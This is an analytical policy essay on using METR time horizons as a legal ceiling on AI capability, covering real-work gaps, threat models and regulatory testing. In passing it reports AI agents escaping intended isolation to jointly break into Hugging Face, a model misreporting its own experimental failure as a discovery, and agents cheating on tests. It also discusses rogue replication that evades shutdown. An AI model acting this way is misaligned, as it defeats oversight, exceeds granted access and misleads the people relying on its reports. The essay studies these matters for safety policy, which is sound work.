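METR warns in the Q&A published with its chart that an AI with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced professional's normal work. By late 2026, researchers had looked for a gap between time horizons and real work in open-source software, inside AI companies, in an office and on the freelance market. In most of these places, the models did far worse than their horizons would suggest. A parliament that wants to forbid AI capable of a month's work needs to know how large this gap is, or it may forbid AI that still fails half the time at a day's work.

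### Messy tasks and unusable code

In their first paper, Kwa and colleagues scored METR's longer tasks on 16 features that make real work harder, such as changing surroundings or irreversible mistakes, and called the total "messiness". Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones. They improved about as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones, which suggests that the trend holds for both. But the average task had only about three of the 16 features and none had more than eight, while they estimated that writing a good research paper would have at least nine. The results therefore couldn't show how agents would do on work as messy as ordinary research.

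METR (2025) then tested whether code that passes automatic tests is good enough to use. It took 18 real requests for changes from two large open-source projects. Each had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. One request was for a function that extracts part of a text by counting characters as a reader sees them, so that an emoji made of several codes stays whole. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour, attempted the requests without seeing the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

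Its code passed those tests 38 percent of the time. METR's success curve for the model gives about 43 percent at 1.3 hours, so the horizon predicted this result well. The researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that a maintainer could merge (add to the project) without much further work. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation.

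Even with 15 failures in 15 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 20 percent. The graders worked for METR, not for the projects. Both projects also have unusually high standards because hundreds of people contribute to them. Someone writing a quick script for personal use wouldn't care about its documentation. METR also used simple agent software and gave the agent no chance to respond to criticism, while human contributors often revise their code after a review.

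The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair an AI attempt that had passed the tests, about a third of the time a maintainer took to do the whole job. By that estimate, the AI would save a good deal of work. But an earlier trial had found that experienced developers on such projects took longer when they were allowed to use AI, and METR ran this study to explain why. Writing instructions and reading the AI's code may have used up the time saved.

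In a later METR comparison, maintainers rejected about half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, mostly because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. The best models of August 2025 passed the tests on 70 to 75 percent of the benchmark's problems. If maintainers would merge half of those solutions, such a model produces usable code for less than 40 percent of the problems.

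The two studies used different tasks and graders, so the difference between half and none doesn't measure progress. METR did notice in 2025 that agents were making partial progress on tests and documentation. It thought usable work might improve as fast as test-passing code but stay some way behind.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI can observe far more real work than METR can. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, includes estimates of how often AI agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers delegate to them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents' success rate without anyone stepping in rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

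An earlier OpenAI report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how the company makes such estimates. An AI classifier examines the researchers' sessions with coding agents and judges whether each task succeeded. It sorts the tasks by how long a human would have taken, which is itself an estimate, as are most of the human times in TH2. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, so even this sample of real work leans toward tasks with a clear result.

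According to the September report, more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. Counting these assisted successes would more than double the success rate for that period. OpenAI announced in the same report that it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a low success rate on much shorter tasks, because a system that can do some three-day tasks may still fail at most of them.

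OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned which jobs the agents do well and stopped handing over the rest, which would raise the success rate even if the models stayed the same. They may also have given harder work to agents they trusted more, which would lower the success rate. Two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Udinmwen (2026), in a TechRadar article on the November report, writes that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. A shift from one kind of work to the other would change the overall success rate considerably.

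The horizons in the table are rough estimates from these percentages. They come from drawing METR's type of success curve through the two success rates, with each rate placed at the logarithmic midpoint of its range of task lengths, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
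| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are much less certain than the others because they lie far below two hours, where the table's data begin. Estimating the 50% horizon for October requires only a short extension of the curve. That horizon is about one eighteenth of the 40 hours that the best models reach on METR's tasks.

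### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

Three days after OpenAI's report, Naam used its data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading. Like METR, Naam notes that automatically scored tasks are tidier than ordinary work. METR had no reliable figures for the strongest models until November, so forecasters had estimated those models' time horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI is a single scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks.

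Naam compared the converted figures with the horizons inside OpenAI and Google. The Google data come from the company's description of Gemini 4 Argon, called a model card. When Naam compared similar models at an 80 percent success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, by factors of 111 and 114.

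For the best models on September 1, the conversion gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The table's figure for October, 16 minutes, is similar. If Naam is right, a chart that appears to show several days of reliable work corresponds to less than 15 minutes in practice.

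Naam lists three objections that readers have raised.

The conversion from ECI may be wrong, but METR's own measurements provide a check that doesn't use it. The best models had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours in November, and 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter, which would make them 7 to 10 hours. That is about a third of the 26.7 hours that the conversion gave for September, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably much too high. But 7 to 10 hours is still 25 to 37 times as long as 16 minutes. Naam's more careful ratio of 33 for OpenAI falls within that range and would hold without ECI.

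**Anthropic is unlikely to be far enough ahead of OpenAI and Google to close the gap.** Naam could not test this directly because Anthropic has not published the same kind of data. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings, so the figure is weak evidence of unassisted success. To close the 33-fold gap, Anthropic would also need a lead of five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. A lead of that size is hard to believe because Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra share the top of the ECI.

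**Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible.** A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an unworkable idea work. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suites, but real work still includes them. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks at every length were impossible, leaving them out would raise the calculated 50% horizon for October from 2.2 hours to about four, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44. Naam's ratio of 33 would fall to about 12. That would explain a good part of the gap, but a fifth is a rather generous assumption.

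An 80 percent success standard is harsh for real work, since even the people METR paid to attempt its tasks failed more than a third of the time. OpenAI's data would be easier to interpret alongside its own researchers' success rate on the same jobs.

The two sets of hours may also measure different things, and this may matter more than the other three differences. METR times contractors who have never seen the code. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long "a human" would take, and if those estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, each hour represents more work than one of METR's. In METR's small comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to do the same work. That could explain much of the 18-fold gap at the 50 percent success rate, but probably not all of it, because the ratio is likely to be smaller on longer jobs.

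Naam's claim that horizons inside OpenAI have risen slowly is weaker, because it depends on using the 80% success rate. In the table, the calculated 80% horizon rose by less than a third from March to October, while the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold, doubling every five months. The agents made their largest gains on long tasks that they had mostly failed before, which holds back the 80% horizon, as Thomas Kwa had warned. The 50% horizon's growth is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than the original paper's seven months.

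So Naam has good evidence that METR's chart doesn't show how long a job an office can hand over to an AI, but that evidence gives little reason to think that real work will stay out of AI's reach for long.

### An office and a freelance market

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the AI's work against the standards they apply to people. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the AI.

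The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. The points the models earned may also have been the easy ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

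An automatic test would probably miss some of the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to write, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style to work from, but it designed a chart so crowded that its message was hard to find. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgment. The same pattern appeared in their results on METR's judgment tasks.

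Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. The evidence comes from one small organization, whose staff wrote the tasks and graded the results, and much of its work is research and writing.

Models are also improving at real work. Epoch removed basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Usefulness can jump while measured ability rises smoothly, because a model can improve from 65 to 95 percent on a task without replacing anybody, and a slightly better successor can then take over the whole task.

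Something like this may have happened in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), where Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents 240 projects, in 23 fields, that freelancers had done for paying clients. The best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5 percent of the projects, and GPT-5's was on 1.7 percent. A reader who commented on Hong and colleagues' article wrote that 46 percent of the failures were below professional standard and another 36 percent were incomplete or malformed.

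The reader quoted those results on November 8, 2026, as if they were still current. The next day Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which puts Fable 5.2 at 41.3 percent and both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent. The share of clients satisfied by the best agent had risen from one in 40 to two in five in thirteen months.

Even so, the index confirms that horizons overstate what models can deliver. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a horizon of about 40 hours, or a week's work, on METR's tasks, so it should have better than even odds on a 12-hour task. Half of the projects had taken the freelancers less than about 12 hours, but Astra succeeded at only about a fifth of all the projects. This is partly because many of them involve design, video or architecture, while METR's tasks come mostly from software. But clients buy that kind of work too,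 and a legislator who hears "a week of human work" may well have it in mind.

### A ceiling that takes effect early

If horizons overstate useful work, a limit in hours takes effect sooner than its wording suggests. Suppose a parliament forbids AI with a 50% horizon above 160 hours, to stop it from doing a month of an engineer's work unsupervised. If the 18-fold gap at OpenAI persisted, a model at the limit would complete about half of the delegated research tasks that take around nine hours, or one long working day.

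People who fear losing control of AI could welcome this as a safety margin. A factor of 18 is a little over four doublings, or 15 months at the recent pace, which is more warning than most precautions a regulator could take would give. The margin would help offset wide confidence intervals and sudden jumps between models.

The gap would be a poor safety margin to rely on, though, because nobody chose its size and it can shrink without any change in measured horizons. Better agent software or training in documentation and judgment could make a model much more useful in an office without changing its score on METR's tasks. The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly results on real projects can change. If a parliament corrected for the gap by raising its limit 18-fold, from 160 hours to 2,880, and the gap then closed, the law would permit AI that could do more than a year's work. It is safer to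 leave the limit at 160 hours and treat any gap as extra margin.

The margin may also be missing where it is needed most, in tasks such as writing programs that break into computers. Maintainers reject code for poor documentation or clumsy style, but an attacker's program only has to work. An automatic test therefore measures nearly everything that matters for such tasks, and the horizon may only slightly overstate a model's ability to do them.

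For developers and their customers, a limit that takes effect too early is a fault in the law, because they would lose systems that can't yet do what the law was meant to prevent. That loss would be large even if the systems usually fail when they work alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that gives an AI model additional training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot was small and used only one task, but it shows how a better model can save people a lot of time while they supervise it and correct its mistakes.

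The same result should worry a regulator who is reassured by AI agents' failures at office work, because most of the workplace figures are for agents working alone.

A company could try to avoid an early limit by asking parliament to measure success on real work instead. This would be hard to enforce because the evidence would come from the company's own records. In OpenAI's figures, for example, the success rate depends on which tasks researchers delegate and which outcomes the classifier can judge. A developer close to the limit could lower its rate by giving its agents harder jobs or letting staff delegate hopeless ones. METR's tasks are less like real work, but the developer doesn't choose them.

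## Would a limit in hours catch the dangers it is meant to prevent?

A legal limit on time horizons only makes sense if AI that can't do long tasks also can't cause the disasters that legislators fear. The case for such a link has three steps:

1. To cause a disaster, an AI would have to complete a long project on its own, such as taking over AI research or surviving on the internet without human help.
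2. An AI that usually fails at long software tasks would also fail at a project like that.
3. An AI with a short enough time horizon therefore can't cause the disaster.

METR reasoned this way about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, when it considered two dangers. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, which could lead to progress too rapid to manage. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of people and evades attempts to shut it down.

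METR projected OpenAI's progress over six months using a deliberately high figure, which only 2.5 percent of its simulations exceeded. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally good model two months before the release. This gave a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Most other projection methods gave horizons below 20 hours, and METR judged even a 20-hour horizon too short for either danger.

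It argues that to do AI research ten times as fast, researchers can spend only a tenth of the original time on each job. In at least some areas, reading and correcting an AI's code takes longer than that, so the AI would have to do nearly all the engineering with hardly any supervision. An agent with a 20-hour horizon still fails half the time at 20-hour tasks, such as rebuilding an old Flash video game just by playing it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an early version of it failed all five attempts at each of two tasks in that range, one of which was to write a program that tells people when and where to stargaze.

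Rogue replication would require even more reliability, because the AI would have to hide from police and fraud investigators. METR also expected agents to do worse in the real world than on its tests. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party.

This argument is reasonable, but METR's confidence that a 20-hour model would be safe doesn't mean that a 21-hour model would be dangerous. At the recent pace, the best models passed 20 hours around August 2026 and had reached about 40 by November. Neither of the two disasters METR described followed. METR did estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, but that measures overall progress, not how much faster each researcher works. A parliament that had set a 20-hour limit would have banned the summer's best models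 without evidence that they could do what it feared.

### Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a voluntary commitment to strengthen safeguards as models improve, already used task length to check for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Testing for this directly is difficult, so Anthropic chose an easier checkpoint, which was whether a model could do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" without help. If it couldn't, Anthropic would assume that it couldn't automate research either.

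If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it for the more dangerous ability and specify the safeguards in more detail, but the model would not be banned. Anthropic also aimed to have met, or nearly met, a higher standard of security against theft of the model by then. Under an earlier version of the policy, early signs that a model could replicate itself would have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic later explained that abilities at that level did not require those safeguards. On LessWrong's page about *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic complained that the company had downgraded a threshold to a checkpoint without giving its reasons.

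Anthropic then had to choose tests to represent the checkpoint, and it used two for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One was a METR task, writing an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. The threshold was success in 20 percent of attempts, and Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, or 33 percent. Anthropic declared this test saturated and stopped using it to rule out the ability. The other was a set of 42 problems from SWE-bench Verified that would each take a person more than an hour. The threshold was solving more than half, and Opus 4 solved 16.6 on average.

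Six months later, only the SWE-bench test was left. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of 45 problems, two short of a majority. METR put the same model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, near the middle of the two-to-eight-hour range, but its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A success curve through those two points gives the model about a 63% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Whether that counts as being able to do such tasks depends on the required success rate, which the policy had not set.

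The answer mattered little, because Anthropic had already introduced the stronger safeguards in May 2025, mainly out of concern about chemical and biological weapons. It was harder to determine whether the models could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would have ruled this out if Opus 4.5 had scored below certain thresholds, but the model roughly reached them. The company therefore also asked 18 employees who used the model heavily, and none thought it could do the whole job. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

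METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious weaknesses in that survey. The most reassuring answer an employee could choose was that the model had less than a 50 percent chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five employees first chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant, and one never directly answered the question. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of outside evidence, including its own evaluations of the model. In this case a measured horizon was more useful than the staff's opinions.

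Anthropic rewrote its policy later that month. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) admitted that capability levels set in advance had been "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because models had clearly come close to some thresholds without clearly passing them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now defines the threshold for automated AI research by a model's effects on research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

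Removing the hours from the threshold did not make it easy to apply. Anthropic revised the new definition in April and again in July, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A threshold based on effects measures the danger more directly, but it may trigger action only after the acceleration has begun, unless the company is willing to act on a forecast.

### Short tasks that need rare knowledge

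METR times people who already have the right background so that its scale does not measure rare expertise. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the aim is to capture something like the number of actions a task requires. He wanted to understand why models that could answer International Mathematical Olympiad questions still failed at chores such as booking a flight.

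Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, pointed out that measuring tasks by time can hide large differences in the knowledge they require. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation may take no longer for someone who knows how, but far fewer people can solve one. Rein agreed that the difficulty of a task for people is also an important measure of AI ability.

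For some dangers, rare knowledge matters more than task length. A virologist might see in five minutes why an experiment failed, while an amateur could spend a year without finding out. An AI that gave the amateur the answer would have done a five-minute task, which no plausible limit in hours would forbid. This is why Anthropic's 2026 threshold for new biological weapons depends on whether AI could stand in for a kind of specialist that may number only a few hundred worldwide, and doesn't mention task length.

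Anthropic's trials suggest that this kind of help doesn't closely follow the horizon. Anthropic asked experts with PhDs to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who could use Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as a group with only the internet, just below the factor of two that Anthropic had chosen as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon more than twice as long as Opus 4.5's, but in a similar trial it was slightly less helpful, and its users made a slightly higher number of critical errors. A regulator watching only the horizons would have expected a large increase in danger. However, this is only one pair of trials, and the protocols written with both models still contained serious mistakes.

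### Dangers outside software

A limit based on software tasks could still cover other fields if AI reached dangerous levels in software first. Rein gives some reason to expect this. METR focuses on software, cybersecurity and AI research partly because the catastrophes it worries about depend on them. Developers also focus on these fields, and Rein thinks extending their training methods to other work may take little more than ordinary commercial effort if the methods are general. He regards this as an open question.

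Anthropic makes a similar assumption when it uses AI research as an early indicator for research on weapons, energy and robotics. METR thinks the assumption is probably right but wants Anthropic to defend it with evidence, for example by comparing AI's performance with that of experts in each field. METR did not investigate this because it lacks expertise in biology and other relevant areas. Because horizons differ widely between fields, such a comparison might show that AI gains some dangerous ability before it reaches the software limit.

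The argument from task length also assumes that the AI must carry out the whole project alone. METR's review describes how AI could greatly accelerate research by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analyzing the results while people decided what to study next. Those people could divide a 400-hour project into 50 eight-hour tasks. A 40-hour limit would allow an AI that could do all of them.

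This weakens the argument most for AI research, where companies have many skilled people to plan and check the work. An AI trying to survive without human help would have nobody to plan or check its work, so a short horizon is better evidence against rogue replication.

### Groups of agents

An AI could also get that help from other AIs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that hundreds had joined the attack.

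METR's horizon tests would not show what such a group can do, because METR runs each agent separately. METR also doesn't count easily divided work as one long task, although large groups of agents can do this kind of work best. Searching a thousand websites for a security flaw is a set of short tasks on METR's scale, even if it leads to a serious attack.

A weak agent can become dangerous when many copies of it run at once. If each of 500 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of breaking into a system, the chance that at least one would succeed would be more than 99 percent. The true figure would be lower, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same ways. But agents that communicate can partly overcome these shared failures, because each can start from what the others have found.

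A law could require testers to measure a group of agents as a single system, but the result would depend on how many agents they included and how they let them communicate. A company could pass the test with ten agents and later run ten thousand. A limit on one agent's time horizon would not prevent this, so a law aimed at attacks like the one on Hugging Face would also need rules about how many agents may work together and what they can access.

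### Tasks that no human has finished

METR places tasks on its scale by how long humans take to complete them, but some tasks have no such time because no human has completed them. In October 2026, Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in theoretical computer science that researchers had tried to settle for more than twenty years. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is extremely hard.

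METR's usual formula can't give this task a length because it averages the times of people who succeeded, and nobody had. Adding up the years researchers spent on the problem would count only failed attempts, which METR leaves out. An expert could estimate how long a person would have needed, but the estimate would be little more than a guess. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, and nobody knows whether a person would have thought of it within a year or only after a hundred.

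Even if testers agreed on how long such problems take people, the model's measured horizon might not rise. On the day it released this proof, OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* puts the number of problems the model had attempted at about 4,000. If testers assigned each problem a human completion time of ten years, the model would have succeeded at fewer than one in ten, far below the 50 percent needed for a ten-year horizon. An AI can therefore do things no person has done and still have an unremarkable time horizon.

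The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale when an AI does a familiar job better than people do. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up code that does heavy calculations for AI. Anthropic estimated that a person would take about an hour to make the code four times as fast and about eight hours to make it 200 times as fast. Opus 4.5's best attempt made it 252 times as fast. Extending the line through Anthropic's two estimates would put this at about nine hours, but nobody has shown that a person could reach that speed at all. If the test only required a 200-fold speedup, results of 201-fold and 2,000-fold would count as the same pass.

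### Horizons of months and years

Thomas Kwa thinks the meaning of a horizon of months or years is unclear even for work that people do complete. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve collaboration. A person working on a three-year project gets comments from a manager, learns what customers want and changes the plan. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace that person if it got the same feedback, or that it could do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks that involve an extended exchange with a person, so its data can't distinguish between these two meanings.

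An AI that needs a manager's advice every week is under some human supervision, while one that can work alone for three years may not be. A law that forbade a "three-year horizon" without specifying whether the AI could receive advice could allow the more dangerous system if testers chose the easier standard.

Kwa also warns that doubling the horizon does not halve the need for people. An AI with twice the horizon might ask for help half as often, but its failures would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. So even a reliably measured horizon of 2,000 hours would not show how much of an organization's work the AI could take over.

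Time horizons can't distinguish between AIs that can do every task people can do, however long. None of them would ever fall to a 50 percent success rate, so all would have an infinite horizon, even if some were far more capable than others. The bill by Sanders and Casar covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. A number of hours can't measure how far a system exceeds human performance, so a legislator who wants to define superintelligence needs a different scale.

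A ceiling could instead forbid AI long before it reaches superintelligence, as a speed limit forbids speeds at which many drivers would still arrive safely. METR and Anthropic have both used task length to conclude that a model was still too weak to pose certain dangers. Their reasoning is most convincing where the AI would have to work alone for a long time, and it somewhat supports setting a limit well below the length of the projects that legislators want to prevent.

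Choosing that limit is harder now than when METR considered 20 hours safe. A 20-hour limit would ban models already in use, and METR's 2025 argument doesn't show that a higher one would be safe. In June 2026, METR doubted that Claude Mythos 5 could fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. That offers some support for a limit of one or two weeks, but METR did not base its doubt on a measured horizon.

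## What would a law have to specify to enforce a limit in hours?

A legislator who wanted to turn the time horizon into a capability ceiling might start with one sentence:

> No person may build or operate an AI system whose 50% time horizon exceeds 24 hours.

These are working hours, so the limit is three days of one person's labor, which the best models of November 2026 would already exceed. The sentence leaves enough unspecified that two competent testers could both follow it and still disagree about whether a model is legal.

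1. The task suite and its version. A new suite would have carried GPT-5 across a three-hour limit. TH1.1 gives unreliable readings above 16 hours, so nobody could use it to prove that a model exceeds 24. It also matters how exactly the tasks spell out what to do. In March 2026, Cotra thought that agents already had horizons of over 100 hours on extremely well-specified software jobs, such as writing a C compiler, although the best horizon on METR's suite was about 12.
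2. The success rate. The clause sets it at 50 percent. At 80 percent, a model with a success curve as shallow as GPT-5's could have a 50% horizon of about 130 hours and still be legal. The clause also doesn't settle whether the agent gets one attempt at a task or several.
3. The reference humans. Newcomers take much longer than people who know the project, so the choice between them can change the limit several times over. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed using the time a large team would need instead. If 50 people could divide a 2,000-hour job perfectly, it would then count as a 40-hour task.
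4. The scaffold and the token budget. The budget caps how much text the model may process, and an agent that runs out of it fails, so a small budget shortens the horizon. The scaffold may matter less. METR (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex, the developers' own coding tools, did no better than METR's simpler scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But o3's horizon on the original tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78 when METR changed its testing software.
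5. The fitting method. Defensible choices add up. In METR's analysis of March 2026, leaving out published tasks and roughly correcting for errors in the human times cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes.
6. The confidence interval. Either the central estimate decides the case, or one side has to show that the whole interval lies above or below the limit.
7. The tester. A developer, a nonprofit and a government laboratory have different access to the model and different reasons to look hard for what it can do.
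8. The date of testing. A better scaffold can lengthen a model's horizon after its release, so a system that passes in January may fail in June. Legislators have to decide whether passing once is enough.

Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The central estimate is half the 24-hour limit, so by that standard the model is legal, but the interval includes 24 hours and so leaves the question undecided. If the upper part of the interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a one in five chance that the true figure is over the limit. With those odds, a prosecutor would fail to prove that the model was over the limit, even under the civil standard of more likely than not, and a developer would fail to prove that it was safely below.

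### What a test takes

A regulator would have to do roughly what METR does now. METR's staff start with a stage called elicitation, in which they set up access to the model and learn how it behaves. They try it on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it, and fix anything that makes it fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

The main test uses a separate, larger set of tasks, with six independent runs per task and about a thousand runs in all. These should take about a day, but staff have to restart runs when the software breaks or a task needs repair. They also check whether the model had a large enough token budget. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people review the flagged runs and decide the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

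Much of that time is spent on human judgment. During elicitation, a tester who keeps adjusting the scaffold will usually find more ability than one who stops early, and a developer near the limit would want the tester to stop early. A statute would need to set a standard of effort, such as requiring testers to try several scaffolds and use the best result. Rescoring is just as open to dispute, because every run that reviewers change from a pass to a fail shortens the horizon. A regulator would have to keep the full records and let a second team check them.

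Building the suite costs far more than running it, but the regulator would build each suite only once, while it would have to spend one to two weeks testing every model. A team that needed two weeks per model could test about 26 a year. That might cover the major releases, but not the many modified versions that companies and hobbyists make from models whose weights are public.

METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and some, such as GPT-5.5, had no horizon in May 2026. METR added Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026, three months after Google released it. A nonprofit can choose its priorities, but a regulator that skipped a model would leave that model's legal status unknown. The law would have to presume untested models either legal or illegal. If it presumed them illegal, as medicines law does with new drugs, a testing backlog would hold up the whole industry.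 If it presumed them legal, developers would benefit from any delay in testing.

### Models that never leave the company

METR publishes a horizon only after a model is public. A developer could build a model above the limit and use it only for its own research, and automated AI research is one of the dangers the limit is supposed to prevent. Outsiders can test such a model only if the developer agrees, and the developer has a large say in the terms.

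METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic, using API access and some information that Anthropic supplied. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. METR had its observations ready on September 23, but they were not published until November 9, after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the text. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

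METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

These terms are reasonable for a voluntary arrangement, because the public learns something it otherwise wouldn't. They would be useless in a prosecution, since the accused would control the evidence. A regulator would need the power to demand access, keep records and publish a verdict without the developer's approval. It would also have to know that the model existed, so developers would probably have to register large training runs before starting them.

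Testing an unreleased model can also reveal the test tasks to its developer, because the model usually runs on the developer's computers, where each task could be recorded. When METR tests models whose weights are public, it uses only hosting companies that keep no data from its tests. A regulator would need the same promise from the developer, which has far more reason to break it, and would need some way to check that the promise was kept. Running the tests on computers that the regulator controls would be safest, but the developer would then have to trust the regulator with a copy of the model, its most valuable property.

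### Banning what nobody can measure yet

Testers can only measure a system that exists, and by then its developer may have unknowingly broken the law under the model clause. A ban on building therefore has to rely on a prediction or on tests during training.

Some campaigners have already drafted a rule based on prediction. A member of their group described it in a comment on Hernández's essay *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*. The rule would ban training any model that has more than a trillion parameters, uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training or is "expected to exceed" 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The word "expected" lets the rule apply before training starts, but it doesn't settle whose expectation counts. A developer might forecast a low score to avoid the ban, while a regulator would know less about the planned training.

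METR has used predictions more cautiously. After testing GPT-5, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose certain risks. It later checked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was such an increment and decided that it was. This approach would suit a licensing system in which a regulator approves a range of future models in advance and tests again if something important changes.

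But the forecasts would be rough. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of nearly five, even though METR could test the model. The interval for a model that hasn't been trained yet would have to be wider. A regulator can refuse a license on evidence like that, because it only has to show that the risk is too high, but a prosecutor would find it very hard to prove that a developer should have expected 26 hours instead of 22.

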